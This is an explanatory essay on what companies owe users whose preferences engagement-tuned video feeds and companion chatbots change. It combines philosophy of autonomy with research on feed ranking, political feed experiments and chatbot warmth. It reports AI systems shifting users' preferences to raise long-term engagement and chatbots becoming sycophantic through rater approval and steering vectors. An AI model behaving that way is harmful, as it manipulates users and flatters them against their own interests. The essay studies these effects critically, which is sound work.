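# Do AI systems that shape what users want owe them more than non-interference?

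## What it means to owe users support

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a person sees, such as the clips in a video feed. A companion chatbot is an AI that people talk to as a friend, partner or confidant. Companies often tune both for engagement, meaning use as measured by clicks, messages, time spent and return visits. Both can also change users' preferences, meaning their dispositions to choose or value one thing over another, from passing wants to settled goals. The ethical question is what companies owe the people whose preferences their products change.

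Marek, an invented user, is a forty-year-old bookkeeper who installs a video app and a companion chatbot in January. He sings in an amateur choir and calls his sister most Sundays. Nobody forces him to use either product. The app's description of its ranking is accurate, the chatbot's opening screen identifies it as software, and he can delete both whenever he likes. By December he wants an old motorcycle to restore, which had never occurred to him before he saw the clips. He would rather talk to the chatbot than to his sister. He opens the feed every evening, and on many evenings he wishes he didn't want to. The choir gave his place to another tenor after he skipped too many rehearsals, and he has since said that he never much cared for choral singing.

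How much a feed or a chatbot contributes to such a change is an empirical question, and Marek might have drifted away from the choir anyway. But suppose the two products caused a good part of the change, and their operators (the companies that build or run them) kept to a standard of non-interference, meaning that they did not coerce, deceive or manipulate him. Definitions of manipulation differ, but it is roughly influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of engaging it.

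On one view, the operators have then done everything they owe Marek, because he is an adult and what he wants is his own business. On another, a company with this much influence over what he wants also owes him some help in forming, examining and revising it. This help would take the form of supportive structures, such as a monthly prompt that asks what he would like to see more of and changes the ranking to match, a record of how his feed has shifted since January, or a chatbot designed to encourage the Sunday calls.

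### Liberties and duties

Much of the vocabulary for this dispute comes from *Two Concepts of Liberty*, a lecture that the philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave at Oxford in 1958 (reprinted as Berlin, 1969). Negative liberty is the area within which a person can act without interference from other people. Only human interference counts, so someone who cannot jump ten feet into the air is not unfree for that reason. Positive liberty starts from the wish to be one's own master, and it concerns who or what controls a person's life. Berlin pointed out that people can have negative liberty without positive liberty, since a liberal-minded despot might leave his subjects a great deal of room to do as they please while giving them no say in who rules them.

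Measured by negative liberty, Marek has lost nothing. No one stopped him from going to rehearsals or picking up the telephone. The question about control is harder to answer in his favour, because a ranking formula that a company chose for its own purposes had a large hand in what he now wants. The philosopher John Christman made the underlying point in a footnote to *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991): hypnosis and subliminal messages don't stop a person from doing anything, they make a person prefer to do something. A video feed is not hypnosis, but it too can work on a preference without putting any obstacle in the way. (Berlin also warned that rulers had coerced people in the name of their "real" selves, a warning that hangs over any plan to help Marek want better things.)

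Duties can also be negative or positive. A negative duty is a duty not to do something to someone, such as deceive them. A positive duty is a duty to do or provide something for someone, such as a parent's duty to feed a child. The two kinds of duty do not correspond to the two kinds of liberty. A duty not to manipulate Marek is negative, but it protects his positive liberty, since it keeps him the one who decides what he is after. A state that pays for a police force performs a positive duty, but it does so to protect citizens' negative liberty by keeping them from interfering with each other.

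Immanuel Kant also distinguishes duties by how strictly they bind. The Kant lexicon's entry *Perfect duties* describes perfect duties as "necessary and owed", and not wanting to comply does not justify an exception. Kant's example is the duty not to make a deceitful promise. Imperfect duties require people to pursue a general end, such as developing their talents or helping others, but let them judge when, how and for whom to pursue it. Kant's *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* lists the happiness of others as one such end.

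A duty with this much latitude is still a duty if it rules out a general policy of never helping anyone. Galvin, in *Kant on Imperfect Duties*, reconstructs Kant's argument that such a policy is forbidden because nobody could rationally will that everyone adopt it. Even if the argument works, it leaves open how much help a person must give, and to whom.

Kant was writing about persons, and applying any of this to companies takes an extra step. If that step is sound, an operator may never deceive Marek, however much it would earn by doing so. If support is an imperfect duty, the operator could choose which kinds of help to build and for whom, but it could not choose to build none. Marek could not then complain that he in particular lacks a monthly prompt. The lexicon entry describes imperfect duties as "meritorious (not owed)", so on a strict reading of "owe", an imperfect duty to support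 users would bind the operator, but the operator would not owe Marek that support. In looser everyday speech, people say they owe help to others without meaning that any one person could demand it.

Some perfect duties require action. A debtor, for example, must repay the debt and cannot choose whom to pay. So a duty to support users could in principle be perfect, if there were grounds for saying that each user has a claim to some definite thing.

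### When a want is one's own

Whether anything went wrong for Marek depends partly on whether his new wants are his own. This is a question about autonomy, the capacity to set and pursue one's own ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes freedom, which concerns the ability to act, from autonomy, which concerns whether the desires that move a person to act are independent and authentic. The entry also separates basic autonomy, a minimal status that most adults have, from an ideal that perhaps nobody fully reaches. Marek plainly has basic autonomy, since he runs his own life, keeps his clients' books in order and answers for what he does. But a person can be autonomous in general and still lack autonomy in one respect, as some smokers do with cigarettes, so it makes sense to ask about his wants one at a time. Philosophers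 have offered several tests of whether a want is a person's own, and these give different results for Marek.

Harry Frankfurt's test looks at the structure of a person's will at a given moment. People have first-order desires to do things and second-order desires about those desires, such as wanting to want the feed less. Frankfurt gives most weight to second-order volitions, which are wishes that a particular desire be the one that moves one to act. An addict who takes the drug while wishing that some other desire would win does not have the will he wants to have. Frankfurt was writing about free will, and philosophers later used his account as a model of autonomy. On the evenings when Marek opens the feed and wishes he didn't want to, he is in a mild version of the addict's position. His wish for a motorcycle passes the test because he is glad to have it. His preference for the chatbot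 over his sister also passes, provided he endorses it wholeheartedly. Critics object that second-order desires have causes too. If a year of conversation with the chatbot produced both the preference and his approval of it, it is not clear why his approval should make the preference autonomous. Appealing to a third-order desire raises the same question about where that desire came from.

Christman answers that objection by bringing in history. Under his 1991 test, quoted in full in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had they attended. The lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. The 2009 version depends on whether someone who reflected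 critically on how a basic value or commitment arose would feel alienated from it, unable to fit it into an acceptable story of their life. Suppose Marek learns from the logs that after he lingered over one motorcycle clip in February, the app served him forty more. He may well not mind, since a friend with a garage could have influenced him in the same way. Now suppose he learns that the chatbot's operator chose its manner of replying because it made conversations longer. He might feel alienated from his preference for that manner, in which case the preference would fail the test, or he might not. Christman (1993), in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, conceded two difficulties: what a person would have felt under other conditions can depend on irrelevant accidents, and a person can love playing the piano while hating how their teacher taught it. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*,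 adds that it is unclear how much alienation counts. If only vehement rejection does, the test is weak, and most of what happened to Marek will pass.

Relational accounts of autonomy, which feminist philosophers developed, look beyond the individual mind to a person's relationships and social conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* sorts them into two families. Causal accounts hold that relationships with parents, teachers and friends build up or stunt the capacity for self-government. On these accounts, Marek's problem is that he has lost touch with the people most likely to ask him what he was doing with his evenings, which raises the serious question of whether the chatbot can do that in their place. Constitutive accounts make social conditions part of what autonomy is. Marina Oshana, for example, requires that a person have actual power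 over the choices that matter to the direction of their life, so an operator's one-sided control over what Marek sees might reduce his autonomy however well he reflects. That is a strong claim to make about an app he can delete, and Oshana's theory deals with conditions as severe as slavery. Constitutive accounts also have feminist critics. *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020) argues that they lead to perverse conclusions about paternalism, the practice of overriding or steering people's choices for their own good. If bad conditions alone can take away a person's autonomy, then respect for autonomy no longer protects people in those conditions from others who think they know better.

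Frankfurt and Christman both give a central place to a person's endorsement after reflection, but they differ over whether the person has to reflect on the preference itself or on how it arose. Relational theorists tend to doubt that endorsement is enough, because people can come to endorse arrangements that oppress them.

### The fox and the grapes

Marek's remark about choral singing is an example of adaptive preference formation, which the social theorist Jon Elster made famous in 1983. A person's preference shifts to fit the options they have, like the fox in the fable who finds that it cannot reach some grapes and decides that it did not want them anyway. The process is unconscious, and it relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. This distinguishes it from learning, where someone tries a thing and finds it disappointing. It also differs from the deliberate self-discipline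 of the Stoics, whom Berlin compared to a man who deals with a wounded leg by cutting it off and training himself not to need it. The Stoic knows what he is giving up, while Marek sincerely believes that he never cared for the choir.

This idea undercuts the simple defence that operators are giving users what they want. Marek would probably report being content in a December satisfaction survey, but if he is content partly because his wants shrank to fit what was left, that is poor evidence that the year went well for him. Adaptation explains only part of the case, though. His desire for a motorcycle is new, and it came from exposure rather than from losing an option.

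An adaptive preference may still be one's own. Philosophers disagree about this, and some treat such preferences as the clearest examples of missing autonomy. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Serene Khader's view that adaptive preferences are compatible with autonomy, and Marilyn Friedman's argument that even a woman who stays in an abusive marriage may have thought critically about her options and endorsed the decision. If so, the same can be true of a man who has lost interest in choirs.

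### Who would bear the duty

A feed cannot owe Marek anything. In *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) argue that AI systems are not moral agents, at least at present, so they have no duties and cannot literally respect or disrespect anyone. AI systems are still subject to standards that Laitinen and Sahlgren call "ought-to-be" norms. For example, a bridge ought to be strong enough for its traffic, though the bridge does nothing wrong if it isn't. Each of these norms has corresponding "ought-to-do" norms for the people responsible, who for an AI system include its designers. In Marek's case, the responsibility falls most naturally on the operator, since a company can change what its ranking formula rewards and a single engineer usually cannot. Saying that a system "owes" its users something is therefore shorthand for saying that its operator does.

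An operator can have many reasons to help users without owing them help. Suppose the video company adds the monthly prompt because tests show that people who answer it cancel less often. This is a sensible product decision that benefits Marek, but it doesn't mean the company had a duty to make it. Laitinen and Sahlgren write that respect for autonomy gives rise to stringent duties, not merely optional reasons, and that only weightier considerations can override those duties. They add that violations matter less where the stakes are trivial, which suggests that Marek's taste in motorcycle clips calls for less concern than his falling out of touch with his sister.

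The difference matters if, after a year, the prompt starts to reduce engagement because people who stop to think about what they want to watch end up watching less. If the company only ever had a commercial reason for the prompt, that reason is gone, and removing the prompt wrongs nobody. If support is an imperfect duty, the company may drop the prompt as long as it keeps helping users in some other way. If each user has a claim to this particular kind of help, the company owes Marek the prompt even though it loses viewing time.

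## How engagement-ranked feeds change what people want

Marek never searched for motorcycles. Clips about them turned up in his feed, he watched some, and more followed. Outsiders know fairly well how a feed selects clips, because platform engineers have published much about it. The effect on what people want is much harder to measure, and most of the large experiments have studied political opinions rather than interests like motorcycles or choirs.

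### From millions of clips to one screen

The platforms keep their exact algorithms secret, but *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes their usual four-stage design, pieced together from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents.

In the first stage, moderation, automated filters remove items that break the law or the platform's rules and flag others that a later stage can rank lower. Removals apply to all users, but the later stages are tailored to each user.

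Candidate selection then cuts what may be millions of items to about 500 that could plausibly interest this user. On a platform where people mostly see accounts they follow, the candidates are largely new posts from those accounts. An app like Marek's, which draws on strangers' videos, typically selects candidates with a smaller version of the scoring model that needs less computation.

In the scoring stage, the system scores each candidate and sorts the list from highest to lowest. Re-ranking then adjusts the list as a whole, because otherwise the top ten items might all be about the same outrage. Instagram's Explore page, for example, penalises successive posts from one author, and YouTube has tested a limit on how many similar videos can appear together. The app then shows the user the top of the adjusted list.

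### What the score counts

The scoring stage is where engagement comes in. Thorburn and colleagues give a simplified formula, which Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, reproduces:

Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

"Pr" stands for probability. The four positive terms predict what Marek will do if the app shows him the item. The weight of 1 on a like sets the scale for the rest, so a comment is worth three likes and a share is worth ten. A share plausibly earns the most because it also puts the item in front of other people. Dwell time is the time he spends looking at the item, and each unit of it is worth four likes. (The formula doesn't fix the unit, so take it to be minutes.)

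The three negative terms describe the item itself, regardless of what Marek does with it. Classifiers estimate the chance that it comes from a fake account, is low-quality news or is clickbait, and these estimates count against it with weights of 6, 7 and 10 respectively. An item that is certain to be shared and to be clickbait gains ten points for the share and loses ten for the clickbait. Terms like these are why Thorburn and colleagues write that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement".

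The numbers are only illustrative. Real formulas have more terms, and companies keep changing the weights. Facebook personalises the weights to each user, and Instagram puts a negative weight on a tap on "See Fewer Posts Like This". If a redesign makes the like button bigger, people press it more readily and a like is weaker evidence of what they value, so engineers have a reason to lower its weight.

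Suppose the system scores two clips for Marek, and neither incurs a penalty. The first is a tutorial on rebuilding a carburettor. The system predicts a 0.10 chance that he likes it, 0.02 that he comments and 0.01 that he shares it, with 0.5 minutes of viewing, so the score is 0.10 + 0.06 + 0.10 + 2.00 = 2.26. The second is an angry clip about a plan to ban old motorcycles from city centres. The system predicts a 0.08 chance of a like, 0.10 of a comment and 0.05 of a share, with 0.6 minutes of viewing, so the score is 0.08 + 0.30 + 0.50 + 2.40 = 3.28.

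The angry clip ranks first, although Marek is less likely to like it. Sharing accounts for 0.40 of its lead, six extra seconds of viewing for another 0.40, and comments for 0.24. The formula gives a comment the same weight whether it is an insult or a thank-you. A clickbait penalty could still reverse the order. If a classifier put the chance of clickbait at 11 per cent, the angry clip would lose 1.1 points and drop to 2.18, just below the tutorial.

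### How one evening's viewing alters the next

The predictions come from past behaviour, both Marek's and other people's. Roughly, as Brown explains, the system works out how users similar to Marek engaged with posts like the one being ranked. Age, location and social connections help establish who is similar, but behavioural history matters most.

This creates a feedback loop. Say Marek watches the angry clip to the end and sends it to a friend. The system raises its predictions for similar clips, from 0.05 to 0.08 for the chance of a share and from 0.6 to 0.7 minutes for viewing time, so the next one scores 3.98. He never scrolled down to the tutorial, so the system has no new data on tutorials and the next one still scores 2.26. He might have watched it for 0.9 minutes. A correct prediction would then have given it 3.86, putting it ahead of the first angry clip, but the system can't correct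 its prediction without showing him a tutorial.

So far only the system's estimate of Marek has changed, but Marek may change too. After forty clips he knows the names of the models and has opinions about carburettors, and he may come to want a motorcycle that he wouldn't have wanted in January. The prediction that he would watch motorcycle clips is then correct partly because the feed acted on it. A log of what he watched looks much the same whether the feed discovered a taste or produced one. The log is ambiguous even about a single evening. Brown lists six possible explanations for a twelve-second pause on a video, including that the viewer hated it and that his spouse was talking to him.

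Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, observed the loop on one of China's largest short-video platforms. In spring 2022 the platform ran a campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a small bonus to the clips' scores for a randomly chosen tenth of its users, and stopped the bonus for each user once one reminder had appeared in their feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Among users given the bonus, late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent during the campaign week and overall use by 2.18 per cent, and use stayed higher for weeks after the platform had removed the bonus.

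Their explanation is that the old feed had shown some users too little celebrity content for the system to detect that they liked it. The reminders produced the missing data, and the system then served more celebrity videos. If so, the experiment is good evidence that a brief change in exposure can alter a feed for weeks, but weaker evidence that feeds create wants, because those users already liked celebrity content.

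Studies conflict on whether such loops narrow what people watch. According to the research review in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), some find that recommendations steer individuals towards more similar items. Others find that each person explores more widely while the audience as a whole concentrates on the same items. Marek's year could fit either pattern, since he began watching motorcycle videos but stopped watching choral music.

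### Why easily satisfied users are worth more

The scoring formula accounts only for the next item. Some recommender systems instead aim to maximise engagement over weeks or months, often by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and adjusts towards those that bring more reward over time. The longer horizon adds an incentive that a one-step system lacks.

In an invented example, Marek will watch choral clips for 6 minutes an evening for as long as the app supplies them. He watches motorcycle clips for only 4 minutes an evening at first, but after ten evenings of them his taste shifts and he watches for 10. A system that maximises his viewing each evening separately shows him choral clips every time and gets 180 minutes over thirty evenings. A system that maximises his viewing over the whole month shows him motorcycle clips from the start and gets 40 minutes in the first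 ten evenings and 200 in the next twenty. That totals 240 minutes, an hour more than with choral clips. No engineer has to intend the change in Marek's taste, or even know about it, because the system is built to maximise minutes watched, whichever preferences produce them.

Micah Carroll and colleagues described recommender systems' incentive to change users' preferences in an extended abstract, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), and a full paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Some preferences are easier to satisfy because there is more content for them. Strong preferences can bring more engagement than weak ones, and predictable users are easier to serve than erratic ones. A system that optimizes for long-term engagement therefore gains by moving people towards such preferences.

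Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users, because nobody can directly observe a real person's preferences. Each simulated user has a preference, represented as a direction on a circle, and tends to pick items that match it. After each pick, the preference drifts towards one that would better suit what the user expects the feed to supply, though the old preference limits how far it moves each time. Users whose preferences lie in two regions of the circle choose less erratically, so a system can get more engagement from anyone whose preferences end up there.

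The long-horizon system moved users' preferences away from where they started and clustered them in one region. A short-horizon system had the same effect, but a weaker one, so shortening the horizon would reduce the problem without removing it. Carroll and colleagues then scored the items users had chosen against three sets of preferences: those users held at the time, those they had started with, and those they would have developed under a random feed, which stands in for having no recommender.

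| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Short horizon | Long horizon | Long horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system scores best on the first row, the only one an engagement dashboard would show. It scores about zero on the second, which means that users, with the preferences they had at the start, would have got nothing out of what they ended up choosing. In Marek's case, it is as if he had looked at the December feed in January and found nothing in it for him.

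The last column shows the remedy. Designers list some changes that they are fairly confident are harmless, which Carroll and colleagues call "safe shifts". These define a trust region, and training penalizes the system for taking users far outside it. Here the harmless cases were keeping one's starting preferences and changing as one would under a random feed. The penalty worked in the simulation, even when the system had to train on a learned model of the users instead of the users themselves. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting drop in engagement as slight, but 5.28 is about 30 per cent below 7.49, which a company that sells advertising might consider a substantial loss.

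Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation has limits as evidence about real feeds. They built an environment in which a long-horizon system would act on the incentive, which may not be true of every real setting. They define a preference as whatever drives the next choice, which leaves out long-term goals. The remedy also penalises harmless changes that nobody thought to list, and a system that froze people's tastes would be no improvement. They reported in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind happens in practice.

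Long horizons are in commercial use. Carroll and colleagues cite work on reinforcement learning by YouTube and Meta that improved real products. Thorburn and colleagues report a more conventional method: some companies, including Google and LinkedIn, let an algorithm choose the scoring weights to raise a single figure such as retention (whether users keep coming back). A formula that scores only the next item can then serve a goal months away. More recent theoretical work has continued in the same direction as the trust region. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), for instance, proposes a budget for how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences. Field experiments have begun to show how changes to a feed affect real people, but the main ones compare whole feeds and cannot isolate the effect of the long-horizon incentive.

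### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The most informative of these experiments took place on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. X let users choose between a "For you" tab, which an algorithm fills and orders, and a "Following" tab, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. X had no part in the study. Of the 4,965 people who finished, roughly three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

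Switching from the chronological feed to the engagement-ranked one moved political opinions to the right. People who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, 4.7 points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was small, at 0.12 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations. A rough split of the sample suggests that Republicans and independents account for most of the change in opinion and that Democrats hardly moved.

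People who switched the algorithm off showed no comparable change. Their scores on the same index differed by 0.02 standard deviations from those of people who kept it on, which is indistinguishable from zero, even though this half of the experiment had about three times as many participants.

The accounts people followed help explain the difference. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed contained about 20 per cent more conservative posts, 27 per cent more posts from political activists and 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations. After seven weeks, 11.7 per cent of those who had switched it on followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who had not. Following an account also changes the chronological feed. In a smaller group who let a browser extension record their feeds, people who had switched the algorithm on had 60 per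 cent more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological tab. Someone who turns the algorithm off therefore keeps seeing the accounts it first showed them.

If this is right, an off switch protects users less than it seems to. Marek could turn off recommendations in December and still find motorcycles in his feed, because by then he follows eleven people who restore them. He chose to follow them, so it is harder to say that the company is still interfering with him.

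The evidence for this asymmetry is limited, though, because the experiment compared newcomers to the algorithm with long-standing users who left it, rather than switching the algorithm on and then off for the same people. The two groups may differ in ways that affect the result, since the chronological feed was not the default and the people using it had chosen it. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics did not change the result, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could explain part of it. The findings also come from one platform in one summer, and another company's algorithm might push users in a different direction or have no effect.

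### The 2020 Meta experiments

Academics and Meta researchers jointly ran three earlier, larger experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election and found no political effect.

In the best-known experiment, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a group of consenting users from the default feed to a chronological one for three months. The study covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (2023). The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), reports that people who kept the algorithmic feed spent 73 per cent more time on the platforms than the average American user, while those on the chronological feed spent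 37 per cent more. On Facebook, the chronological feed carried 69 per cent more content from untrustworthy sources and 43 per cent fewer uncivil posts. But political polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

In a second experiment, the same lead researchers removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, which cut the political news they saw by more than half. Participants knew less about the news afterward, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. In the third experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes they had specified in advance.

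These results may be consistent with the X experiment, despite appearing to contradict it. All three Meta experiments altered or switched off the algorithmic feed for people who already had one. The X experiment also found no effect when it switched the algorithm off for existing users of it. Gauthier and colleagues argue that Meta's algorithm could have shaped its users' opinions and follows years earlier, so removing it for three months would not reveal the effect. This argument reconciles the findings, but it doesn't show that Meta's algorithm ever had such an effect. Testing that would require switching the algorithm on for people who had been living without it, and Facebook had few such users in 2020.

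The null results have other possible explanations. The leaders of the Meta project, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, suggested that three months might be too short, or that people get their politics from many places besides Facebook. Tech Policy Press, in *What can we learn from the first studies*, adds that survey results on stable attitudes generally don't change in response to short-term changes in a product. It also argues that a chronological feed is a poor baseline for strong claims about the algorithm unless readers know which posts were eligible to appear in it, because a feed of only friends' original posts would probably perform very differently.

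The algorithmic feed used for comparison was also unusual. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues point out that during the experiment, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. They estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 per cent in that period. This mainly undermines the finding that the algorithm showed people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed did. It casts less doubt on the finding of no detectable effect on attitudes, although Bagchi and colleagues warn that other findings might not replicate either. Meta's part in the research is another reason for caution. The lead academics took no money from the company and had the final say over the text, but the project's independent evaluator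 called the arrangement "independence by permission" (UTS, *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare*, 2026).

All these designs also miss any effect that ranking has on users by changing what people post. Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, make this point about the chronological-feed experiment. If an algorithm rewards angry posts, people write more of them, and users on a chronological feed see those too. Changing the feeds of a few thousand volunteers does not change the incentives of the people who post.

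### Opinions, follows and deeper values

Newer work suggests that feeds can shift even attitudes that are hard to change, though only a little. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 election. They tested five alternative rankings, most of which favoured posts that appeal across party lines or challenge stereotypes. Taken together, the rankings reduced affective polarisation, meaning dislike of the other party relative to one's own, by about 0.03 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale of warmth towards each party, the gap narrowed by about 1.5 points. That is tiny for any one person, but it would undo about two and a half years of growth in the gap, which has widened by an average of 0.6 points a year over the past few decades. Stray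 and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because content creators would then adapt to it.

The preferences in Marek's case range from passing wants to settled goals, and the experiments cover only part of that range. They measured opinions about current events, the priority people give to policy issues, feelings about political parties, time spent, and accounts followed. Following an account comes closest to a change in what someone wants, because the user chooses to do it and continues to experience the effects. Party allegiance, a more settled commitment, did not change over seven weeks on X.

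None of these experiments was designed to measure whether people came to care less about their families, their faith or an old hobby, or whether they would stand by their new opinions once told what had caused the change. Applying Christman's test of autonomy would require the second measurement. A study relevant to Marek's year would have to start with people who are new to a feed, follow them for at least as long as he used his, and ask about the things they cared about before they installed it.

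## How chatbots change what people want

A feed can only choose among clips that other people have made, while a chatbot writes each reply from what the user has just typed, so it can respond to Marek's account of a quarrel as easily as to his interest in carburettors. Research on chatbots is closer to his situation than the feed experiments are. It covers attachment, the wish for more AI company, and people's willingness to make up after an argument.

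### How approval turns into flattery

A language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then fine-tune it, often using human ratings. People compare pairs of replies, and the developers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which reply people will favour. The chatbot is then trained to produce replies that the preference model scores highly. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of these ratings record what people like at the time, which may not be what serves them in the long run.

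Suppose Marek skips his sister's birthday lunch because he is tired, and asks the chatbot whether he did anything wrong. It could reply that he had every right to rest, or that she was probably hurt and he should ring her. If 60 people in 100 prefer the reassuring reply, the preference model learns to score reassurance slightly higher. No one asks Marek a month later how things are with his sister, so the scores don't reflect that. Suppose also that half of the chatbot's drafts are reassuring, and that the software generates four drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. It keeps a reassuring draft unless all four advise him to ring her, which happens one time in sixteen, so a 60 per cent preference leads to a reassuring reply 94 per cent of the time.

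Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 people talk to assistants with different opinions and personalities. Participants preferred assistants that shared their opinions, and found them more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. Matching the user's personality had little or no effect.

It is less clear that real training exaggerates this taste as much as my invented numbers would suggest.

 

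Sharma and colleagues, whose two lead authors work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, tested a preference model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used 360 prompts likely to draw out replies that make a judgement or decision for the user, and had the preference model pick the best of up to 32 replies to each. Giving it more replies to pick from barely changed how often it picked one of this kind, so the preference model neither encouraged nor discouraged such replies.

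### Turning one model's warmth up and down

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how far a single model, Llama-3.1-70B, behaved like someone seeking a relationship. At the warm end, it joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed a personal interest in the user, while at the cold end it was formal and impersonal. Comparing two commercial chatbots would reveal little about warmth, because they differ in many other ways.

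They did this with a steering vector. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to those at one layer. Kirk and colleagues trained theirs on about 16,000 pairs of warm and cold replies, until adding the vector made the warm reply more likely and subtracting it made the cold reply more likely. The altered state is *h* + λ*v*, where *h* is the model's usual internal state, *v* is the vector and λ is the dose. The trials used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

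Instructing the model to be warm would have been simpler, but users can get a chatbot to stop following an instruction. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point warmth scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

The vector increased sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery, as well as warmth. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 37 to 89 per cent over a slightly wider range of doses than the trials used. The trials therefore measure the effect of a chatbot that is both warmer and more flattering, which is probably what people get in practice too.

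For the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person a dose, a type of topic (either personal and emotional matters or British politics) and a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. In a second trial, another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Most of the analysis compares people who had a warm model (a dose above zero) with those who had a cold one (below zero).

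After the first session, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points, because ratings for the warm models had fallen and ratings for the cold ones had risen by about the same amount. Participants did not find the warm models more helpful at any stage.

For the training method described above, developers usually collect ratings after single conversations, when a warm model has its greatest advantage. The ratings therefore overstate how much people will enjoy the warmth after a month.

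### Liking less and wanting more

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. People usually want what they like, but in some addictions they pursue a thing harder while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues looked for a mild version of this pattern.

The main measure of wanting was how sad people felt each Friday that the week's conversations were over. Sadness was 6 points higher on average with warm models than with cold ones. It rose by about 2 points a week across the whole trial, and faster with warm models. At the end of the month, people who had talked to a warm model also scored 5.8 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship in future. In the single-session trial, warmth made no detectable difference to this intention a month later, so the change seems to require repeated use.

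The researchers also let people spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44 per cent did. The odds of doing so were twice as high after a month as after a single session, although Kirk and colleagues had not randomly assigned people to the two trials. Warm and cold models did not differ on average in how many goodbyes they received.

Among individual participants, 23 per cent came to want the AI more while liking it less, and 45 per cent came to both like and want it more. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who talk to a warm model instead of a cold one, one extra person comes to want the AI more while liking it less. When the conversations are also about personal matters, it is one extra person for every 11.

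These measures of wanting have weaknesses. The rise in sadness came mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the model, and some regret at the end of a pleasant routine is normal. Participants were also paid to follow a fixed schedule, so they couldn't show greater wanting by using the model more. Liking and wanting also diverge in good relationships, since excitement fades in a long friendship while attachment deepens. Kirk and colleagues answer that attachment between people deepens along with mutual understanding, whereas their participants felt less understood by the AI as the weeks went on, especially with the warm models.

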